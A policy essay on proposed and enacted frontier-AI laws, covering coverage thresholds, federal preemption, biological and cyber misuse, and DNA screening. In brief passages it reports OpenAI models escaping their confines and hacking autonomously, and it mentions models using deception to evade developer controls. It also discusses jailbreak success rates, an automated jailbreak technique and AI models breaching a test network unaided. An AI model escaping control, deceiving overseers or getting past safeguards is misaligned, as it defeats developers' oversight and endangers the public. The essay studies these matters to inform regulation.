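# Laws to prevent misuse of AGI while development continues openly and cooperatively

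## What these proposals combine and where the law stands

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a possible future AI system that would match or exceed people at most intellectual work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) borrows a slightly stricter definition, of an AI that "equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks". It adds that experts disagree about how to measure AGI, whether anyone can build it, and when. Because it is hard to attach legal duties to such an unsettled term, lawmakers regulate "frontier models" instead. These are general-purpose models at the leading edge, which most US legal texts identify by the amount of computing used to train them.

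These proposals would let companies continue developing AI, require them to be open about it, encourage companies and states to cooperate, and set legal limits on misuse before harm occurs. They go further than some economists, who would add nothing to existing law, but stop short of the outright ban on the most advanced systems that some lawmakers want. Three US states and the European Union have enacted laws of this kind. Congress has several bills and drafts before it but has passed none.

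### The four parts and the problem behind each

Development continues because a halt would also have downsides. Bommasani and colleagues name medicine, clean technology, agriculture and education among the fields that frontier AI could transform. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers build in and what governments demand, so the question is how to build AI as well as whether to. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells frontier models, and has an obvious interest in the answer. Still, his argument explains the purpose of the other three parts, which all try to change how AI is built.

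AI companies hold most of the technical knowledge about what their models can do, and Bommasani and colleagues found the industry opaque in key areas, with no settled norms for disclosure. Openness measures that address this shortage of information include published safety plans, incident reports, outside testing and protection for employees who speak up. A developer can be open about risks in these ways while keeping its model entirely private.

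Cooperation is meant to solve a problem that no company can solve alone, because a developer that slows down or tests for longer may lose the lead to a rival. Companies that face the same attackers may also hesitate to coordinate for fear of antitrust law. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. The same month, the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced a bill with a narrower aim. It would let developers share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, with safeguards against anticompetitive conduct.

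The fourth part, legal limits set in advance, is for harms too large to repair. A court can order compensation for a leaked database, but it can't meaningfully do so for an epidemic. Another reason for such limits, given by Schiff (2026) in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, is that Congress left social media companies to regulate themselves, which Schiff believes failed. The proposed limits range from a duty to write and follow a safety plan to a ban on releasing a model.

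These parts are hard to separate in practice. A regulator cannot set a sensible limit on release without test results, and it will have trouble getting those unless the law requires disclosure. Companies will also not readily accept a limit that does not bind their competitors.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person, company or government deliberately causes with an AI system, as when a criminal has a model write code to break into a hospital's records. Loss of control is harm that no human intends, caused by a system acting against the intentions of its developer and its user. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had escaped their confines, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A second item from the office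 describes the event as an autonomous hack.

The legal difference is whether there is a culprit. In the hospital case, criminal law already covers the intruder, and the open question is what the developer should have done to prevent the intrusion. The July hack had no intruder in that sense, so criminal law, which usually requires intent, is of little use. The precautions also differ. Amodei ties misuse to the safeguards developers put on a model and how they test those safeguards, and loss of control to how carefully they train the model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will withhold it when something looks wrong.

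The dangerous ability may be the same in both cases, though. A model that can find and exploit software flaws is a risk both when a thief uses it and when it acts unprompted. The federal debate of 2026 drew on both fears. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Those capabilities mainly raise worries about misuse, while the OpenAI disclosure three months later concerned loss of control.

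A law confined to misuse would therefore have missed the July incident. Most US texts avoid this gap by regulating "catastrophic risk", roughly a foreseeable risk that one incident will cause 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, whether or not a human intends it. Under the California and New York laws, a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls is a reportable safety incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft of June 2026 left this case out. The draft was also broader in one way, because it did not require that anyone had been harmed.

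### Rules before harm and liability after it

A preventive rule sets requirements that a developer must meet whether or not anyone gets hurt. California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024, for instance, would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Under a liability rule, the developer chooses its own precautions and pays for the harm if they fail. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill of December 2026, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

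Liability works better than rules set in advance when companies know more about a danger than officials do, because it lets the companies choose the precautions. It works badly when the damage exceeds what a company could pay, or when victims cannot trace their injury to its source. Rules set in advance avoid those weaknesses, but officials have to know which precautions work. Frontier AI is difficult for both approaches because the companies have the expertise and the harms in question could bankrupt any of them.

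That is a reason to use both, and several proposals do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on one blueprint for regulation, treats liability for severe harms as the backstop that would give the other obligations consequences. It also calls liability the hardest piece to define, since the blueprint states it as a single principle and leaves the workable standard for later. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, wants developers that comply with a federal regime to get no immunity from state-law claims for doing so. Companies may reasonably object that they would bear the cost of the rules without gaining any certainty from them. But a full exemption would remove the reason to take precautions the rule-writers had not thought of, and there will be many of these in a field that changes this quickly.

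### A ban at one end, existing law at the other

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Reason magazine reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). The best reason for a ban is that nobody can yet show how to keep such a system under control, and a failure might leave no chance to try again. If companies build first and test as they go, safety depends on how good the tests are.

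The economist James Broughel has argued for leaving AI to existing law. The best argument for this is that computer intrusion, fraud and making biological weapons are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses, and courts can apply negligence and product liability law to the facts of each case as it arises. A legislature that writes special rules now has to guess, and its wrong guesses will prevent inventions without anyone knowing what was lost.

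Events have not settled the debate. The OpenAI incident poses a problem for a purely criminal-law approach, because no person set out to commit the hack. It less clearly supports a ban, since the company disclosed what had happened and lawmakers could respond within days. Someone who favors a ban would reply that the next incident may be harder to recover from, and supporters of the middle approach cannot prove otherwise. Their approach does offer a way to learn more while development continues.

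Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. The poll suggests that the public favors rules of some kind, but "guardrails" could mean almost anything other than existing law, so it is weak evidence of support for any particular bill.

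### From SB 1047 to the bills of 2026

California tried a strict version first. State Sen. Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to assess the risks of their models and adopt reasonable safeguards before release. It would also have required outside audits and created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models. Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of use, and wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

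That month Newsom asked three scholars to advise on guardrails: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The central principle of the resulting California Report of June 2025 is "trust but verify". Under this principle a government lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have the expertise, but requires them to disclose those practices and ensures that someone independent can check their claims. Bommasani and colleagues endorse no particular bill. They also do not cover the full range of ways people can misuse AI, so the principle is more useful for learning about a risk than for deciding what to forbid.

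The principle responds to what Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call an evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify*. A government that acts early may lock in policies that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. Disclosure partly resolves the dilemma because it is useful even if the fears prove exaggerated, and it produces the evidence for stricter rules if they prove justified. Bommasani and colleagues also argue that evidence should include modeling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other industries, so that a legislature need not wait for the first disaster before acting.

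In July 2025, within weeks of the report, Wiener proposed amending another bill, SB 53, to increase transparency requirements and strengthen whistleblower protections. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that this bill and its counterparts in New York and Michigan had moved away from SB 1047's most disputed provisions, such as liability for developers. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they measure and limit catastrophic risk. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state.

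New York and Illinois followed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Across the states, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. That makes the laws easier to comply with, but it also suggests they have changed company behavior less than their number implies. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last. Some of them helped design the approach, including Cuéllar, who now works at Anthropic.

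Congress started 2026 much further apart. The Free State Foundation (2026) describes two proposals from March, a 291-page discussion draft by Sen. Marsha Blackburn for a national AI framework and a 13-page bill from Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt data center construction until Congress had passed safety and employment protections. On June 4, Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a more moderate draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance because of the override.

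In July Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of that draft into the FRONTIER Act, with independent audits and transparency reports for large developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill then stalled along with the rest. By September 17 eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and that on September 29 AI executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, who had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month.

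The proposals nevertheless grew stricter. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, and Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Maloy argues that companies should be able to show they have done their homework before powerful systems go into wide use. The full SAFE AI draft followed on December 2, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate the next day.

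Hashim and colleagues find that all three proposals include a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations, and the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a sharp change from June. The proposals differ in how much they leave to the developer. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verifiers to check a developer's safety work. MONITOR also uses outside verifiers but requires government approval before release. SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside the companies, and is the only one that would allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim, who plainly favors strong regulation, ranks SAFE AI first but says its biggest problem is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

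These texts include much of what Newsom vetoed in 2024, such as outside audits, a dedicated regulator and the power to keep a model off the market. Their prospects are uncertain. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Key date | Central device |
|---|---|---|---|
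| California SB 53 | In force | Signed September 2025 | Published safety framework and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet in effect | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 | Published safety framework and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | By October 2026 | Published safety framework and incident reports |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | Duties apply since August 2025 | Documentation for all such models; risk assessment and mitigation for the most capable |
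| FRONTIER Act | House bill, not passed; revised version released | Introduced July 2026; revised November 2026 | Checks by independent verifiers |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, not introduced | Text released December 2, 2026 | Government evaluators inside companies and binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill, not passed | Introduced December 3, 2026 | License required before release |

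## Choosing who makes the rules and which developers they cover

Few AI companies have models that could cause a catastrophe, so requiring all of them to write safety frameworks would mostly produce paperwork. Drafters therefore need a test that identifies the developers whose models could, ideally one that a company can apply to itself before it starts training. They also have to decide whether Congress or the states should set the test, and how to update it as the technology changes.

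### Five ways to draw the line

Most US laws and bills start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, as do the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training begins, because they have to reserve the chips. The bill also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that adapt an existing model), so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. But the danger depends on what a model can do, which compute doesn't measure.

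A revenue test spares companies that could not afford to comply. California's SB 53 reserves its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers mainly have to report on each new model and give notice of serious incidents. Revenue is easy to check, but a developer can train a very capable model years before it sells anything.

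A spending threshold covers some of those laboratories, since training costs money even if they never have customers. The FRONTIER Act uses both spending and revenue to define two higher tiers. A large frontier developer has taken in more than $50 million over the past 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Both tiers must publish safety frameworks and hire auditors, and the top tier must also retain a licensed independent verifier. The bill counts spending regardless of how a company accounts for it, so companies can't use accounting choices to stay below the threshold.

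Measured capability would be the most direct test, but someone has to examine a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. A developer that wants to avoid coverage has little reason to examine its model thoroughly. US texts mostly use capability at a second stage, where developers already above the compute line set their own capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that line because of its capabilities or reach.

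Finally, a law can cover whole companies rather than particular models. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft statute by a former White House adviser on AI, takes this approach and has no compute threshold. It requires a safety framework from any developer that spends at least $1 billion over 36 months on "frontier AI research and development", which Ball defines partly as work that aims to match or surpass typical human cognition. That is close to a definition of AGI. Covering the whole company suits risks that arise from everything it does, including poor security and internal experiments, but Ball's definition depends on purpose, which a company can describe however it likes. Separately, a developer with 25 million monthly US users must publish an account of how its models are meant to behave if minors may foreseeably use its products.

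### Four invented developers

The table applies three of these texts to imaginary companies. All the dollar figures cover the past 36 months.

| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | Ball's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: model above 10^26 operations, $3 billion spent, $10 million revenue | Frontier developer, lighter duties | Frontier developer, lowest tier | Framework required |
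| Start-up: model above 10^26, $2 billion spent, $300 million revenue | Frontier developer, lighter duties | Large | Framework required |
| Giant: model above 10^26, $60 billion spent, $90 billion revenue | Large | Very large | Framework required |
| Small-model firm: matches a frontier model with 4 × 10^25 operations, $1.5 billion spent, $2.4 billion revenue | Outside the law | Outside the law | Framework required |

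Both California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act put the giant in their highest tier, though only the federal bill separates it from other large developers. The start-up has too little revenue to count as large under SB 53, but the federal bill would require it to publish a framework and pay for an annual audit. Conversely, a developer that earned $600 million last year but spent only $700 million on AI in three years would be large under SB 53 and in the lowest federal tier.

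Strangely, neither text would require the laboratory to write down how it manages catastrophic risk, even though it has trained a frontier model and spent $3 billion, because both require revenue for the higher tier. The June draft of the Great American AI Act was weaker still. It set a $50 million revenue floor for every frontier developer, as Future of Privacy Forum points out, so the laboratory would have had no obligations under it. The FRONTIER Act removed that floor only from its lowest tier. Removing the revenue requirement from the higher tier as well would be a sensible fix, since a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford to write a safety framework.

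Neither text covers the small-model firm, despite its size, because the financial tests apply only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold. Ball's draft covers it, but only because it spends so much. If the firm had matched frontier models while spending only $300 million, none of the three would have covered it.

### How developers slip past the line

The small-model firm is the case to worry about, because efficiency gains will make it more common. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today, enough to trigger the law, would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, and the law would no longer cover a developer who built its equivalent. Cheaper chips would also lead developers to train quite ordinary models with more compute than the threshold, so the law would miss more of the capable models and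 cover more of the ordinary ones.

Distillation can achieve the same thing faster. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model picks up much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't count the larger model's compute toward the smaller model's total. Under the bill's section on emergency orders, an order against one model also applies to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But the order binds only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them, so it might not cover an unrelated company that had copied the model.

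The bill could also cover companies that adapt someone else's model. Its count includes both the original training run and any modification a developer applies to a "preceding foundation model". A small business that fine-tunes a published frontier model could therefore become a frontier developer by accident, and have to publish reports and disclose incidents. The bill should specify whether it is meant to cover such businesses.

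Models that a company uses only internally count toward coverage, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on training, not release. But the main duty on the lowest tier is to publish a report when deploying a model, and "deploy" means making it available to a third party. The laboratory in the table could use its model for its own research for years without triggering that duty. Developers in the large tier must also report risks from internal use, but the laboratory's $10 million in revenue is below that tier's $50 million floor.

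The bill covers foreign developers that operate in US commerce, such as a company selling access to Americans. Enforcing it is harder if the developer has no US offices or assets and publishes its model for anyone to download. The government would have nothing to collect a fine from, and might not have a reliable figure for the developer's compute or spending. This weakens every threshold equally, so it is more of an argument for cooperation between countries than for choosing one measure over another.

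A company could also divide itself into smaller ones. To prevent this, the texts combine the figures of affiliated companies, but the FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. Ball's definition covers both direct and indirect control, and counts a 25 percent voting interest as control.

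### One national rule or several

When Congress writes its own law, it can override the state laws permanently or for a fixed period, or set a minimum and let states go further. Each of these options has appeared in federal drafts since 2025.

The broadest attempt to override state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The moratorium offered almost nothing in place of the laws it would have blocked. Later proposals narrowed the override and paired it with federal duties.

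Ball's draft presents its override as a three-year "learning period". During that time, states could not impose new duties on developers' training, testing or release of models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure, and mental health. They could still enforce general laws and regulate how businesses use AI. Federal transparency rules are meant to reveal more about the technology while it is still young, and courts are meant to handle injuries in the meantime through ordinary negligence law. But disclosure includes safety assessments, so the learning period would cover much of what the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois require.

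The Great American AI Act draft also set a period of three years but defined the subject more broadly. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the draft would override any state law "specifically targeting" the development of AI models, with exceptions for general laws and for laws on use or deployment. The boundary between development and use is difficult to apply. For example, a state may regulate the chatbots that companies offer to children, but a company may only be able to comply by changing how it trains the model.

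Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does, not just how its drafters describe it. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. On that reading, the draft would also have displaced a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office accepted that the draft would displace one California law on disclosing training data.

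Section 9 of the July FRONTIER Act is much narrower, though it has no end date. It bars states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and set terms for their own purchases. The narrower scope won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the earlier draft, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

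Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act still has problems with its wording and timing. It forbids "new substantive obligations", and a court could read "new" as sparing the laws already in force. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan indicates the opposite intention, since it lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Section 9 also has no delayed start, while large developers would get up to a year to publish their first federal framework. For some months, a developer might have no legal duty to publish a framework.

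The third problem is that neither state nor federal law would require the small-model firm to report a serious incident. Section 9 blocks state incident reporting rules for any AI model, but the federal reporting duty applies only to frontier models. It is less clear whether the same gap exists for disclosure and audits, because the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models. Overriding state rules only for developers with a matching federal duty would avoid the gap.

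The case for a single national rule is that a developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. If each state sets its own rules, the strictest large state in effect governs the whole country, even though only its own voters elect its legislators. Rep. Scott Peters, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said he prefers uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, a collection of congressional press releases.

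Bullock also argues that if AI comes to threaten national security, the serious regulatory work will fall to the federal government, which has far more expertise and money than any state. Building an agency that can do this work takes years, so Congress should start early. Relying on states has limits. Illinois's law, for example, requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, so terms such as "best practices" will remain vague.

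Opponents reply that the patchwork is mostly hypothetical, at least for frontier safety. The three state laws use nearly the same definitions and require nearly the same documents. Where they differ, as in how quickly a developer must report an incident, a company can follow the stricter rule everywhere. Opponents also point to Congress's record of inaction. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Bullock's objection is mainly about the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when the risks may be greater and Congress may again be unable to act.

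The reply seems stronger for now. The capacity argument is a good reason to create a federal regulator, but Congress can do that without overriding state laws. Uniformity would save companies some money, though not much while the state laws are so alike. This could change if states set conflicting technical standards, such as different tests that the same model must pass before release. Bullock would accept federal rules on audits, transparency and incidents that replace state rules on only those subjects, and section 9 comes fairly close to that.

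The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the November revision of the FRONTIER Act all set a federal minimum. The FRONTIER Act as introduced still contains section 9, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists that version as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Senate has not settled on a federal minimum either. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that combined an override of state laws with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models.

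### Keeping the thresholds current

Overriding state laws makes it more important to keep federal definitions current, because states can no longer fill the gap when one becomes outdated. The July FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write rules on the minimum content of safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and the criteria for when a change to a model or framework is big enough to need fresh scrutiny. Without those criteria, a developer could release a long series of upgrades and treat each one as minor.

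Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for staying flexible as capabilities change. That is fair about safety practices, since licensed verifiers would assess them and the statute contains no detailed technical standards. The bill is less flexible about which developers it covers. The Under Secretary must review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, taking account of advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency", but can only raise them.

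Raising the dollar thresholds makes sense, because inflation gradually pushes smaller companies over a fixed threshold. Raising the compute threshold would also exempt developers whose models have become ordinary. But efficiency gains make small models more dangerous too, and if the Under Secretary concluded that a firm with a small model posed a catastrophic risk, the bill would let them do little more than decline to raise the thresholds. The bill should let the Under Secretary lower the thresholds as well as raise them, or designate individual models by capability, as the European Commission can. Congress would have to write this power into the statute explicitly, since courts have lately been skeptical of agencies that read their own authority broadly.

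California's SB 53 instead requires periodic recommendations on whether its definitions need updating, and the draft Great American AI Act would have required them every year from 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The recommendations can be to broaden or narrow the definitions, but they don't change until the legislature acts. New York's law gives its regulator some power to make rules.

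A sunset clause, which ends a provision on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, puts more pressure on a legislature but also carries more risk, because a useful provision can lapse over a dispute about something else. Roll Call reported that political objections to a federal cybersecurity agency had helped hold up the long-term renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about threats without antitrust liability.

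It therefore matters which provisions expire. The Great American AI Act draft would have ended the override after three years, along with the powers of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that was to run the federal system. Ball's draft ends only the override and keeps the federal transparency duties. If Congress then did nothing, developers would still have to publish their safety frameworks, and the states could legislate again.

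## Preventing misuse by users: biological weapons and cyberattacks

Laws can counter malicious users by punishing attacks, requiring developers to make their models harder to misuse, or controlling other things attackers need, such as synthetic DNA or rented computing power. How much to rely on each approach depends on how much current models help attackers, which differs between biology and hacking.

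### How much help attackers get

The best public evidence on biology is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

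Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. People with AI did tend to get further. Of those with AI, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterward, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn laboratory skills more easily by watching than by reading.

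So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to complete the core tasks. At the completion rate they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate for newer models, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. The trial included no trained biologists or teams, and participants didn't have to obtain DNA because the laboratory supplied all the materials. The result is decent evidence that chatbots in mid-2025 did not give beginners the skills of a virologist, but it is weak evidence about later chatbots.

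The evidence on hacking is newer and more worrying. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which built the network, reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

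AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the new network in every completed run, without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 such runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both Astra models built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

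A real attacker would have a harder time, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no defenders on duty, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But few companies defend themselves as well as Zero Energy's designers did, and almost anyone can afford $168. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical". OpenAI uses that label for a model that can, among other things, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

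### Punishing the attacker

Existing laws against making biological weapons and breaking into computers also cover attempts, so the police can intervene before an attack succeeds. These laws place the duty on users and burden honest ones very little, although security researchers who test systems in good faith have long worried about how broadly prosecutors might interpret the computer crime statutes.

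Criminal law works only if the authorities can find the attacker and the attacker cares about being punished. Hackers often work from countries that will not extradite them, and someone willing to start an epidemic may not expect to survive it. Better attribution (tracing an attack to its source) would help the authorities find attackers, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026) treats it as a form of deterrence against biological attacks. Longer sentences for using AI would not make attackers easier to find or more concerned about punishment, since federal law already allows life imprisonment for biological weapons offenses.

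It is also unclear whom to punish when an AI carries out most of an attack. In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) welcome laws against human misuse but think they will become insufficient as AI systems become able to cause catastrophes without a human intermediary. They argue that threatening the AI itself would not work, because an AI whose goals conflict with ours already expects people to shut it down and so has nothing more to lose. They propose giving such systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that they have something to lose. This depends on AI systems responding to incentives much as companies do, which nobody has shown. Their argument supports the frontier laws' precautions against loss of control more than it supports any change to the criminal code.

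### Safeguards on the model

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate filters over what users ask and what the model answers, and close accounts with suspicious patterns of use. The state frontier laws let developers choose which of these safeguards to use.

These measures burden honest users more than criminal law does. A vaccine researcher may ask the same question as a terrorist, and a security engineer often has to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it. A model that refuses their requests is less useful for defense. Monitoring also lets a company, and sometimes a government, see what people ask in private.

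A malicious user can evade safeguards with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, or by dividing a project into questions that each look innocent. SecurityWeek reported that, in OpenAI's testing, GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5 percent of cyber-related jailbreak attempts, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 83 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer that monitors its accounts may cut the user off after a few. Even so, the risk from repeated attempts suggests that a law should cover monitoring and account closures as well as refusal rates. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique for generating jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems, so no developer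 should rely on refusals alone.

Tiered access is meant to reduce the burden that safeguards place on honest users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The developer then has a duty to check users as well as prompts, which makes sense when the same answer is useful to one person but could help another cause harm.

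Requiring users to apply for access favors established institutions. A large bank can easily prove that it has a security team, but an independent researcher or a small laboratory in a poor country may struggle to. An attacker could get around the requirement by stealing an approved user's credentials, setting up a plausible company, or recruiting someone who already has access. Restricting a specialized tool also achieves little if outsiders can rebuild it, so AISI has tested whether coding agents can re-create published biological AI tools from limited information.

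For now, the company alone decides who gets access. A law could require developers to publish their criteria, answer applications within a set time, offer an appeal, and keep records of what approved users do with the model. It should probably not list the eligible professions, since the list would go out of date and exclude people with good reasons for access that legislators hadn't thought of.

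### Screening DNA orders

Someone who learns from a model how to make a virus still needs the DNA. Laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies or make it on benchtop machines. Suppliers and machine makers have the duty to screen orders, which means comparing each one with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checking that the customer is real and has a legitimate use for the DNA. Honest customers face higher prices, identity checks and occasional false alarms as a result.

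Screening of synthetic nucleic acid orders was long voluntary for suppliers in the United States. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy from suppliers that screen, but suppliers vouched for their own compliance. On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced the framework with a policy that includes verification and penalties. The new policy takes full effect in October 2027.

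The new policy requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must reject jobs that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

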